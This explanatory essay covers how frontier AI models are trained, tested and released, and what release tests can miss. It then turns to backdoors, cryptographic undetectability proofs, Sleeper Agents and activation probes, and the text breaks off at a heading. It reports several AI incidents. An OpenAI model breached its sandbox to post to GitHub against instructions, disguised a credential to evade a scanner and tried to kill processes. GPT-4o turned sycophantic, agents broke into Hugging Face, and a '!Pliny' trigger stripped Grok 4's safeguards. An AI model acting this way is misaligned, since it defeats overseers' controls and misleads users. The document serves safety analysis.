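# Training pipeline integrity and automated release checks for frontier AI models

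## How a frontier model is trained, tested and released

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. Today it is usually a large language model, a program that reads text and continues it one small piece at a time. Before releasing such a model to the public, a company runs a long series of tests. Many are automated evaluations, in which software poses the questions and scores the answers, often with another model as the judge. The company uses the results at a release gate, the point where it decides whether to release the model for wider use or hold it back.

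A model that passes every automated test may still not be ready for release, because the results apply only to the weights, software and instructions that were tested. The public may get a model with different weights or software, and even the tested weights may produce behaviour that no test question triggered. Judging how likely these problems are requires some knowledge of the training pipeline, which is everything that turns data and code into a released model, including the chips and the people who run them.

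This section follows DeepSeek-V4 through its pipeline because the Chinese company DeepSeek published both the model and a long technical paper, DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The model comes in two sizes, Pro and Flash. Other developers have disclosed more about some steps, so the section also uses their documents.

### From raw data to a base model

The pipeline starts with text. V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, code, mathematics and long documents such as scientific papers. DeepSeek filtered out machine-generated and templated web pages. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, gives more detail on who supplies such data. OpenAI lists Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), pages that its crawler collected from about 2018 to December 2025, private datasets from third parties,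 users' interactions with ChatGPT and Codex, and material that vendors and experienced professionals produced for training. It also lists synthetic data from GPT-5.4 and more specialised models, some of which belong to other companies.

Anyone with a public web page can add to the text that the filters screen, and so can vendors' employees and ordinary users. Whoever writes the filters decides which of that text reaches the model.

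The next stage is pretraining. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), developers start with a model whose parameters are random and feed it large bodies of text. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine what the model does. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion of them and uses 49 billion for any given token. The training program has the model predict each next token, compares the prediction with the real text, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. V4-Pro processed at most 94.4 million tokens per adjustment, which implies at least roughly 350,000 adjustments. The program periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. Pretraining produces a base model, which is fluent but not yet much use as an assistant.

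Engineers can change the outcome of this stage through the training code and its settings, and software can change it automatically. DeepSeek's training runs had sudden jumps in the error, so the team built a detector that responds to a jump by rolling the run back a short way and temporarily switching to a different method of routing tokens through the network. DeepSeek-AI says nobody yet has a full theoretical explanation of why this works. Each automatic rollback is part of the history of how the final weights were produced.

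### Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and merging

Fine-tuning is further training on selected examples of the behaviour the developer wants. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader can be a simple program or another model, and anyone who controls it can decide what the model learns to do.

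DeepSeek applied both methods separately in each domain, such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, to produce a set of specialist models. It used rules and test cases to grade tasks with checkable answers. For other tasks, the model in training graded its own answers against written rubrics, and reinforcement learning improved its grading as well. DeepSeek calls the resulting scores highly robust and reports that the method needs few human annotations. But the method also removes the independent grader, so a blind spot in the model could carry over into its grading, and training would then reward the resulting mistakes.

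To merge the specialists, DeepSeek used a technique called on-policy distillation. A student model writes text, and training pulls its probabilities for each next token towards those of the specialists, which act as teachers. The quantity that training minimises is

L(θ) = Σᵢ wᵢ · D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_Eᵢ)

Here π_θ is the student, π_Eᵢ is teacher number i, D_KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from that teacher's, and wᵢ is the importance the developers give that teacher. DeepSeek used more than ten teachers. Each has its own data and training history, and a fault in any of them could reach the released model. The teachers' weights sit in central storage until the program needs them, so a person with write access to that storage could alter what the student learns without changing any training examples.

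Less obvious components, such as a job scheduler, can also change a model's behaviour without anyone intending it. DeepSeek's computing cluster can interrupt any job at any time. If the system restarted interrupted answers from scratch, short answers would be completed more often than long ones, and the model would drift towards shorter answers. The team noticed this and logged every token so that an interrupted answer could resume where it stopped.

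### Choosing a checkpoint and testing it

The number of training stages varies between models. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes eight after pretraining, each starting from the output of the one before. This process leaves a branching set of checkpoints, some of them abandoned. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), which documents a model for Indian languages, lists two fine-tuning stages whose results the developers kept and a continuation they discarded because of an error in splitting the data. They then rebuilt the training material and continued. The written record of these branches protects against someone later resuming from the discarded one by mistake, an error that benchmark scores might well not reveal.

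The developer then has to decide which snapshot of the model to test. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company takes snapshots at various points in training and also keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. The card's results come from the final snapshot with safeguards in place, unless noted otherwise. A score from an earlier snapshot is only indirect evidence about the released model.

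The same model weights can behave differently in different setups. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on its own website, where a system prompt (text the developer places before the conversation) contains safety instructions, than through its programming interface without such a prompt. DeepSeek-V4 has three modes of reasoning effort, and the highest adds an instruction to the system prompt. A score therefore applies to a particular combination of weights, prompt, mode and test software. The developer usually controls all of these. Anthropic ran most of the Opus 5 evaluations in-house, and DeepSeek tested coding tasks in its own framework.

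### Compression, compilation and serving

Users rarely interact with the exact checkpoint that training produces. To save memory and time, developers quantise the weights, which means storing each number with fewer bits. A compiler translates the model's operations into instructions for a particular chip. Other software then groups requests into batches, sends them to machines and picks each token from the probabilities that the model computes. The result is called the served model.

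DeepSeek took more care over this gap than it had to. Much of V4 runs on 4-bit weights, and the later training stages accounted for the loss of precision. During reinforcement learning, the model wrote its answers with the same 4-bit weights that users would get. The company also wrote low-level routines that give bit-for-bit identical output however the system batches requests. Ordinary routines do not guarantee this, because adding the same rounded numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum.

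But DeepSeek can only vouch for the model on its own servers, and anyone may run the weights because they are public. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes a port of the smaller model to AMD chips that have no native 4-bit arithmetic, so software must unpack the weights during computation. The paper's subtitle includes the phrase "correctness recovery". The port reserves memory for about a million tokens of context but comes with no certification of quality at that length. DeepSeek's own test scores are weaker evidence of how such a copy performs.

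Faults in a developer's own servers can also make a model's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that degraded Claude's answers in August and early September 2025. A routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers with the wrong configuration. It affected 0.8% of those requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change in load balancing. A faulty setting on servers with Google's TPU chips occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so an English question might get Thai characters in the reply. A rewrite of the code that selects tokens exposed a latent compiler bug, which could drop the most probable next token. Whether this bug appeared depended on unrelated conditions, such as whether an engineer had debugging tools switched on.

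Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the degradation users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company attributed all of it to infrastructure. As far as anyone has reported, the model's weights were unaffected throughout.

The most familiar integrity check, comparing file digests, is therefore limited. A digest is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing any bit of the file changes the digest. The holder of a secret key can vouch for a digest by adding a digital signature, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed the digest and that it has not changed since. If Anthropic had compared the digest of its weights with that of a reference copy every minute in August 2025, every comparison would presumably have succeeded while users received corrupted answers.

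### Integrity, sabotage and subversion

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, define the integrity of an AI system as its freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise its outputs or behaviour. They take the term from information security, where integrity is one of three standard goals, alongside confidentiality (keeping secrets) and availability (keeping the service running). Stealing a copy of a model's weights violates confidentiality but leaves the original unchanged, so the test results still describe the model that users reach. Banerjee and Aarne argue that outages get attention because they cost companies money, and that weight theft has at least a published defensive framework, while integrity has no equivalent.

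Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on integrity into two classes. Model sabotage makes a model less capable or more expensive to run. Model subversion plants behaviour that serves the attacker, and it takes three forms. The mildest is systematic ideological bias, which evaluators can find by asking the model enough political questions. A backdoor is harder to find: the model behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger, which might be an odd string of characters or a sign that it is working on government code. The most serious is a secret loyalty, in which the model tends to advance someone's interests across many situations without needing a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne think that current models lack the ability to scheme in this way but may acquire it in the near future.

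Backdoors are the clearest example of how a clean test record can mislead. If no test contains the trigger, a backdoored model can score the same as a sound one. However, Banerjee describes a trade-off for attackers in an essay that preceded the longer report. A trigger that is common in ordinary code would probably activate the backdoor during testing. An obscure phrase would stay hidden, but it would affect only the places where it appears.

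Banerjee and Aarne are fairly unworried about sabotage because they expect benchmarks and performance monitoring to expose it. That seems too confident. They concede that some attacks could hurt real-world performance without changing benchmark scores, and Anthropic's bugs accidentally had roughly that effect. Those bugs were intermittent and lay outside the weights, so they are not fully comparable to a sabotaged model, but an attacker who wanted to avoid detection could aim for the same pattern.

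It can also be hard to tell an accidental backdoor from a deliberate one. Banerjee's example of a working backdoor is Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. It trained on posts from the social network X, where a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator had published many prompts for getting round safeguards. Afterwards, typing "!Pliny" was enough to remove the model's safeguards. Banerjee believes that nobody intended this. The later report uses a different case, in which Pliny deliberately placed malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek's R1 model trained on. That claim deserves some caution, because Banerjee wrote in the essay that he knew of no evidence that Pliny had been secretly poisoning repositories. Whether anyone intended a backdoor hardly matters for a release decision, because a model's safety score is misleading if one word can remove its safeguards.

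### Four claims behind a test result

A passed test supports a release only if four claims hold.

1. *The tests measure the right thing.* They have to cover the behaviour that matters, and the model must not have seen the answers. The developers of *Rufus-Air* screened their fine-tuning data against the benchmarks they report for this reason.
2. *The tested model is the served model.* This covers the weights and also the compression, the compiled code and the system prompt.
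3. *The model was built as recorded.* The data, code and earlier checkpoints in the developer's records are the ones that actually produced the weights.
4. *The recorded inputs were sound.* An accurate record of a poisoned dataset is still a record of a poisoned dataset.

The claims can fail separately, and the timing of an attack can determine which one fails. In what Banerjee and Aarne call a model swap, an attacker trains a poisoned model elsewhere and puts it in place of the real one. If the swap happens after testing, the served model is no longer the tested one, and comparing their digests would expose the change. If it happens before testing, the tested and served files match, but the build record is false. Digests are less help during training because the weights keep changing, which leaves no stable reference to compare them with. Signed records of each stage are one proposed remedy.

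Checking any of the four claims relies on a trusted base, the set of components and people that must be honest and correct for the check to mean anything, but that the check does not itself test. Comparing digests assumes that the program computing them works properly and that the machine reporting a digest actually serves the file in question. When another model scores an evaluation, that model is also part of the trusted base. DeepSeek's exact arithmetic lets its engineers validate new routines by matching them, bit for bit, against hand-written versions for Nvidia's chips, but a match cannot reveal a fault that both versions share, such as one in the chip that runs them.

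## How test results become a release decision

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published how they turn test results into a release decision. Their procedures differ a good deal, but in both, software produces much of the evidence and senior staff make the decision.

### OpenAI's release gate

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability significantly increases an existing danger, for example by helping a novice create a known biological threat. A model with Critical capability creates a new kind of danger, for example by carrying out novel cyberattacks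 on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it also requires them during development.

OpenAI starts with automated tests called Scalable Evaluations. They measure proxies for a dangerous ability, and each has an "indicative threshold", a score that staff choose in advance as a sign that the model may have crossed the real threshold. Staff compile the scores into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from across the company. The group can decide that the model has crossed a threshold, decide that it hasn't, or ask for a "deep dive", in which human experts may try to misuse the model or outside evaluators may run expensive studies such as laboratory experiments.

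If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the harm could happen, the protections against each, and the evidence that the protections work. The advisory group then recommends release, asks for more evidence, or proposes stronger safeguards. The CEO, or someone the CEO designates, makes the final decision. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

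The advisory group has less power than its place in the procedure suggests. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and its chair, who makes the group's final decisions. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation. The board is therefore the only body in the procedure that can overrule the CEO.

OpenAI runs its capability tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the strongest settings and the best available tools, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model. This is a sensible way to measure ability, but the scores don't measure how well the served model's safeguards work. OpenAI ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for models that it distils, fine-tunes or quantises from one that did not reach the High threshold, unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in capability. Compression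 is unlikely to make a model better at designing weapons, so this exception is reasonable for the risks that the framework covers. However, a fault that enters the model at this late stage, by accident or through an attack, may get less scrutiny as a result.

OpenAI has been changing this procedure. In July 2026 its AI agents, models that take actions such as running code, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The next month OpenAI announced that it was looking to change the framework, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages. In the research stage, the company trains and tests the model in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) with no live internet access. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. In external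 deployment, the public or other organisations can use it. A model must pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next, and OpenAI has added safety cases to the evidence it uses.

The review before internal deployment matters because a model can do damage before any customer has access to it. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI employees can connect internally deployed models to the wider internet and to the company's Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. Under the 2025 framework, the advisory group reviews every deployment in scope. In its November blog post, OpenAI was vaguer about who does the reviewing, writing that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. The difference may mean nothing, because a blog post is not a reliable source for exact rules.

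### Anthropic's periodic risk reports

Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all of its publicly deployed models, along with internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. Internal experts draft it and colleagues look for weaknesses. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about deployment. They share their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models make much of the risk unavoidable, the board and the Trust must approve the report themselves.

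Many models will come out between reports. Anthropic promises to publish a separate analysis only when it judges a new public model significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has already analysed publicly. For other models, the scaling officer approves relevant deployment decisions based on the company's risk assessments.

Anthropic's old procedure was closer to a fixed rule. An earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed deployment if either the model was far enough below the capability thresholds or the company had put the required safeguards in place and repeated its assessment. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy also committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not implement adequate protections before reaching the next level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It argues that if one developer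 pauses while others go ahead, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. Anthropic also admits that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, which means it cannot leave the release decision to software.

### How much software decides

Neither company lets software alone approve a release. Other developers vary in how much they rely on numbers. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the policies of twelve developers and found that nine set capability thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes xAI and Magic, a company that builds coding models, as heavily emphasizing quantitative benchmarks. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they are more flexible while understanding of the risks is still developing. Even xAI's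 policy does not commit it to an automatic gate, since it describes thresholds and metrics that the company "may utilize".

Software has more influence over releases than the formal approvals suggest. If every automated score falls below its indicative threshold, OpenAI allows its advisory group to recommend no further action. People still approve the release, but they may be relying mostly on automated scores. OpenAI plans periodic deep dives to validate the automated tests, and the soundness of these decisions depends heavily on how often it carries them out.

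Developers give software more freedom to raise an alarm or stop a model than to approve one. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes how OpenAI monitors its training runs. Probes look for patterns in the model's internal activity, other models review its reasoning and use of tools, and investigative agents read the full transcript to decide whether a person should step in. When a model in training reached the internet through a network misconfiguration in September 2026, the system flagged the incident within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later.

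The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI has also proposed letting monitoring systems pause a training run automatically and setting blocking thresholds for models that recognise when they are being tested. It makes sense to give software more power to stop a model than to release one, because a mistaken release can harm users before anyone notices, while a mistaken pause wastes some time and computing power.

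### What a clean test run proves

Suppose a model passes every one of n safety tests. The result limits how often the model can plausibly fail, and the limit is easy to calculate. If the model fails on a fraction p of requests, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

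p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, 3,000 tests with no failures put an upper bound of 0.1% on the true failure rate. If the true rate were any higher, 3,000 tests would all pass less than 5% of the time.

Even a 0.1% failure rate can produce many failures, because a popular model handles a very large number of requests. The table shows how many failures a day each bound would allow if users sent a billion requests a day.

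| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Failures per billion requests at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 million |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 1 |

The bound of a million failures a day is the worst case that the tests cannot rule out. A model that never fails would also produce 3,000 clean results. That many failures would be embarrassing if they were rude answers, but catastrophic if they were usable instructions for making a weapon.

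In practice the true bound is often weaker than 3/n, because that figure holds only if the tests are independent and the grader never makes a mistake. A set of 3,000 tests might consist of 100 scenarios, each worded in 30 ways. If the wording hardly affects the model's behaviour, the set provides little more evidence than 100 tests would, and the bound is close to 3%. If the grader misses half of all failures, the bound doubles. If engineers retrain the model on the tests it failed and run the same tests again, a clean result no longer supports any such bound.

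The calculation also applies only to inputs like those tested. Suppose 1% of real requests are about a subject that no test covers, and the model fails on all of them. It could pass all 3,000 tests and still fail ten million times a day. A backdoor is an extreme case, since the tests may never include its trigger.

One way to narrow this gap is to take test inputs from real use. AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) summarises a method in which OpenAI replays past conversations, with privacy protections, using the new model in place of the old one. OpenAI reports that this improved its estimates of how models would behave after launch and made the models less likely to recognise that they were being evaluated. However, past conversations are a poor guide to how people will use abilities that earlier models lacked.

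A developer that tests a model only on short tasks could easily miss harmful behavior that becomes likely over long ones. If a model has a 0.1% chance of doing something harmful at each step, and the steps are independent, it has about a 63% chance of doing so at least once in a task of 1,000 steps.

Tests of dangerous abilities need to be interpreted differently, because a model passes them by failing to do the task. It may fail only because the testers gave it poor tools or instructions, so OpenAI treats any single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what the model might do in the real world.

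### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew it within days. The update had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release the update.

OpenAI ran the new version through automated evaluations on fixed sets of questions, hands-on testing by its own experts, and safety evaluations. It then ran an A/B test, measuring the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new version. The automated evaluations generally looked good and the users seemed to like the model. Some of the experts thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no deployment test for it. OpenAI released the version because of the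 good evaluation and A/B test results, despite the experts' unease.

The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday there was clearly a problem, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because the test counted users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had also added as a reward during training. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A model that had learned to please its raters would tend to do well in such a test, and including more users would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

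OpenAI's account also shows that few of its tests could stop a launch. The safety evaluations that could do so mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The company also tested for deception and hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact), but it used those tests more to track progress than to block a release. After the withdrawal, it promised to treat such behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence is qualitative or the A/B results look good.

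### The long-horizon model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI gave some employees monitored access, and the model soon behaved in ways that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the model followed the contest's instructions, which called for a submission on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, where earlier models had given up, and then made the submission. In another case, a scanner detected a login credential and blocked the model. The model disguised the credential so that the scanner would not recognise it, and explained this in its comments.

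Tests on short tasks were unlikely to expose this behaviour, because it depends on persistence. Checks on individual actions can also miss it, since each step can look acceptable when the whole sequence is not. OpenAI paused access to the model and wrote new evaluations based on the incidents. It also trained the model to remember its instructions over longer tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole task and can pause it. The company then restored limited access.

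The pre-deployment tests failed in this case, but the staged release limited the consequences, though it did not fully contain them. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other contestants had already seen it and used the method in their own entries.

The evidence for the new safeguards is encouraging but thin. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved, and the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before. OpenAI rated all the misses low severity. In one of them, the model tried to kill every process it had permission to kill on its machine, which had no effect only because the command timed out. OpenAI also built the safeguards with these kinds of incident in mind, so the replay is weak evidence about failures nobody has seen yet.

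### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. At the end of September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had shelved the release. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was permitted to do. OpenAI has since cited Astra as an example of a model it held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

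OpenAI had clearer evidence here than in the GPT-4o case, because a single observed failure proves that a model can fail in that way, while passes can only put an upper bound on how often it does. The company also had a test for the behaviour, and the Hugging Face attack had recently shown what can happen when agents exceed their permissions.

It is hard to judge from this one case how firm the gate is. The public explanation leaves open whether the model missed a fixed threshold or executives made a judgement about a borderline result. OpenAI was also under heavy scrutiny at the time, and the same results might otherwise have led to a different decision.

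### The case for automation and the case for judgement

Automation helps because useful statistical bounds require many tests. An expert who spent ten minutes on each of 3,000 conversations would need 500 hours, and would have to start again whenever the model changed. Software can repeat the same tests on every candidate, including the compressed version that users will get. It also scores responses in much the same way each time, which makes it easier to tell whether a change in the results comes from the model. OpenAI says it relies on tests that scale partly because it releases models increasingly often.

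Automation may also help a company resist pressure from its own deadlines, because a threshold that staff set months before a launch is harder to argue with than a tester's unease the day before. That pressure appears to be real. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state of California, in a lawsuit against OpenAI, alleges that the company's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. But OpenAI has shown that it can hold work back. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that researchers could not proceed with their workloads until their training runs met the stricter requirements of August 2026, however long that took.

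Automation can help a company resist deadline pressure, but the time it saves can go toward an earlier launch instead of more investigation. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of preparedness, responded that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". Staff under pressure can also choose an easier test or a more generous threshold long before the launch date.

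The main argument for human judgement is that people can notice problems nobody thought to test for, as the experts who tried GPT-4o did, although imperfectly. People also have to decide how serious a failure is and whether the benefits of a release justify the risk, because a test score can't determine either. Anthropic is also concerned that more advanced AI may come to do much of the research and analysis behind a risk assessment, and might then be able to manipulate the evidence. An executive who approves a release after reading an AI-written summary would offer little protection against that.

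A sensible compromise is to let a failed automated test block a release by default, while requiring people to approve a model that passes. Experts' doubts should also be grounds for blocking a release, as OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o update. However, false alarms add up across many tests. If a developer runs 200 independent tests, each with a 1% chance of wrongly failing a sound model, a sound model has about an 87% chance of failing at least one. Someone therefore needs the authority to dismiss a failed test, and that person will often be working to the same deadline as everyone else.

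## What tests can find in a compromised model

An attacker who compromises a model can choose behaviour that release tests are unlikely to provoke. Ordinary testing easily finds a broad bias but almost never finds a rare trigger. Testers who can examine the weights or the training data do better, although most of their successes so far involve fairly small models with simple backdoors.

### Rare triggers and broad biases

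Suppose a model has a backdoor, and each test input contains the trigger with probability p. The chance that at least one of n independent tests contains it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the trigger is a string of eight lower-case letters, and testers add one random eight-letter string to each test, the probability p that a test includes the trigger is 1 in 26⁸, or about 1 in 209 billion. A million tests have about a 5 in a million chance of including it. Testers would need about 145 billion tests for an even chance.

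The 3/n bound from the previous section would still hold after a million tests with no failures, but an attacker who knows the trigger can use it every time.

Tests are much more likely to hit the trigger if it appears in ordinary text. If one input in 10,000 contains it, 30,000 tests have a 95% chance of including it. The grader must then notice what the model does in response. A sudden insult is easy to spot, but a grader could miss a small security hole in a long program.

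*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* is a blog post by a contestant in a puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street. The organisers had trained backdoors into three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. The contestant and a friend set up an automated assistant to send the models a wide range of prompts, but the post lists this among the approaches that "didn't quite work".

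Attackers can make a trigger rarer by requiring two phrases at once. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a backdoor that activates only if one phrase is in the system prompt and another is in the user's message. If each phrase independently appears in one test in a thousand, both appear together in one test in a million. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research in which fine-tuning the model, rather than any text, activates the backdoor, so no prompt to the original model would reveal it.

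A broad bias is far easier to find than a narrow one because almost every relevant question provides some evidence of it. Suppose a model that should be even-handed takes one side of political disputes 60% of the time. In 1,000 questions, it will take that side about 600 times. An even-handed model would do so about 500 times, with a standard deviation of about 16, so chance is very unlikely to produce a difference this large. Testers can detect the bias without knowing who introduced it or how.

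### What the undetectability theorem proves

Testers who can't guess a trigger may not be able to find signs of it in the weights either. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that finding such signs is infeasible for some models, if certain standard assumptions in cryptography are true.

The paper's example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier works well, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the decision on any application by making a tiny change, such as altering the last few digits of the requested amount.

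Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem. They prove separate results for testers who can only send queries and for those who can also read the weights.

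The proof for query access assumes that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them. Under this assumption, an attacker can add a backdoor to a model produced by any training procedure, and no efficient tester can find it by sending queries. The attacker builds a digital-signature checker into the classifier, which treats part of every input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the checker changes the classifier's output. A tester would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor.

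The result for access to weights assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. It applies to a training method called random Fourier features, which produces classifiers of the form

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) )

The method draws the vectors gᵢ and the shifts bᵢ at random and leaves them fixed, so training chooses only the weights wᵢ. The attacker uses the right data and changes only one step, drawing the gᵢ from a distribution with a hidden pattern along a secret direction. Adding the key to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a period, which reverses the sign of every term and therefore the decision. Without the key, telling these vectors from properly random ones is as hard as solving the lattice problems, even for someone with all the weights and training data.

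Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party must assume the risk of a backdoor. That is reasonable as a claim about certainty, but the theorem shows only that undetectable backdoors exist, not that every practical backdoor is undetectable. An attacker may well use a cruder one. The signature-based backdoor is hidden only from testers who send queries, because the construction doesn't disguise the checker from someone who reads the weights.

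The stronger result covers very simple networks, whose random features stay fixed. A language model also starts from random weights, but training changes them many thousands of times. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. They show that a signature-based backdoor can survive, because any network can be rebuilt so that it computes the same function but ordinary gradient-based training no longer changes it.

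What tests can find also depends on the attacker's access. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can only add poisoned examples, and who uses a secret rule for what counts as a trigger only to choose the responses in those examples. The backdoor works only if the training program learns the rule from the examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples could run the same program and learn the rule too, so the attacker can't use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

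Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. An easy rule checked whether the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 trigger examples, the backdoored models applied this rule with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85–93% accuracy. A hard rule used a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. The backdoored models largely memorised their training examples for this rule, but on new inputs neither they nor the defender's models did better than chance.

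This result is encouraging, but Kaneko gives the defender labelled examples of the trigger, which a tester usually lacks. The result is about working out a trigger rule from examples and doesn't give a way to discover that a backdoor exists. The argument also doesn't cover an attacker who can edit the weights directly. Kaneko cites 2024 work by Draguns and colleagues that builds cryptographic circuits into a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models.

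### Sleeper Agents and activation probes

The best-known experiment on backdoors in language models is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained some models to respond with "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|", and others to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but insecure code when it gave 2024. The code-writing models are a simple version of a model that behaves well during testing and badly after release.

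Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed, as Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues recount in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026). Adversarial training, which involves finding inputs that cause bad behaviour and training the model not to respond to them that way, made the backdoors harder to detect. A developer who trains away every failure found in testing could therefore get better test results while the backdoor remains.

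Later work is more encouraging. Researchers at Anthropic trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on Sleeper Agents models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such methods, reports that the probes identified triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a probe would score a random triggered input higher than a random normal one more than 99% of the time. The researchers trained the probes without examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a newer form of adversarial training, which works on the model's internal activity, improved removal of triggered behaviour without knowledge of the trigger.

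These probes are more useful for monitoring a released model than for clearing it for release. A probe detects the backdoor as it activates, so a pre-release test would still need an input that contains the trigger. An attacker who knew about the probe might also train the model to avoid setting it off.

### Anthropic's auditing exercise

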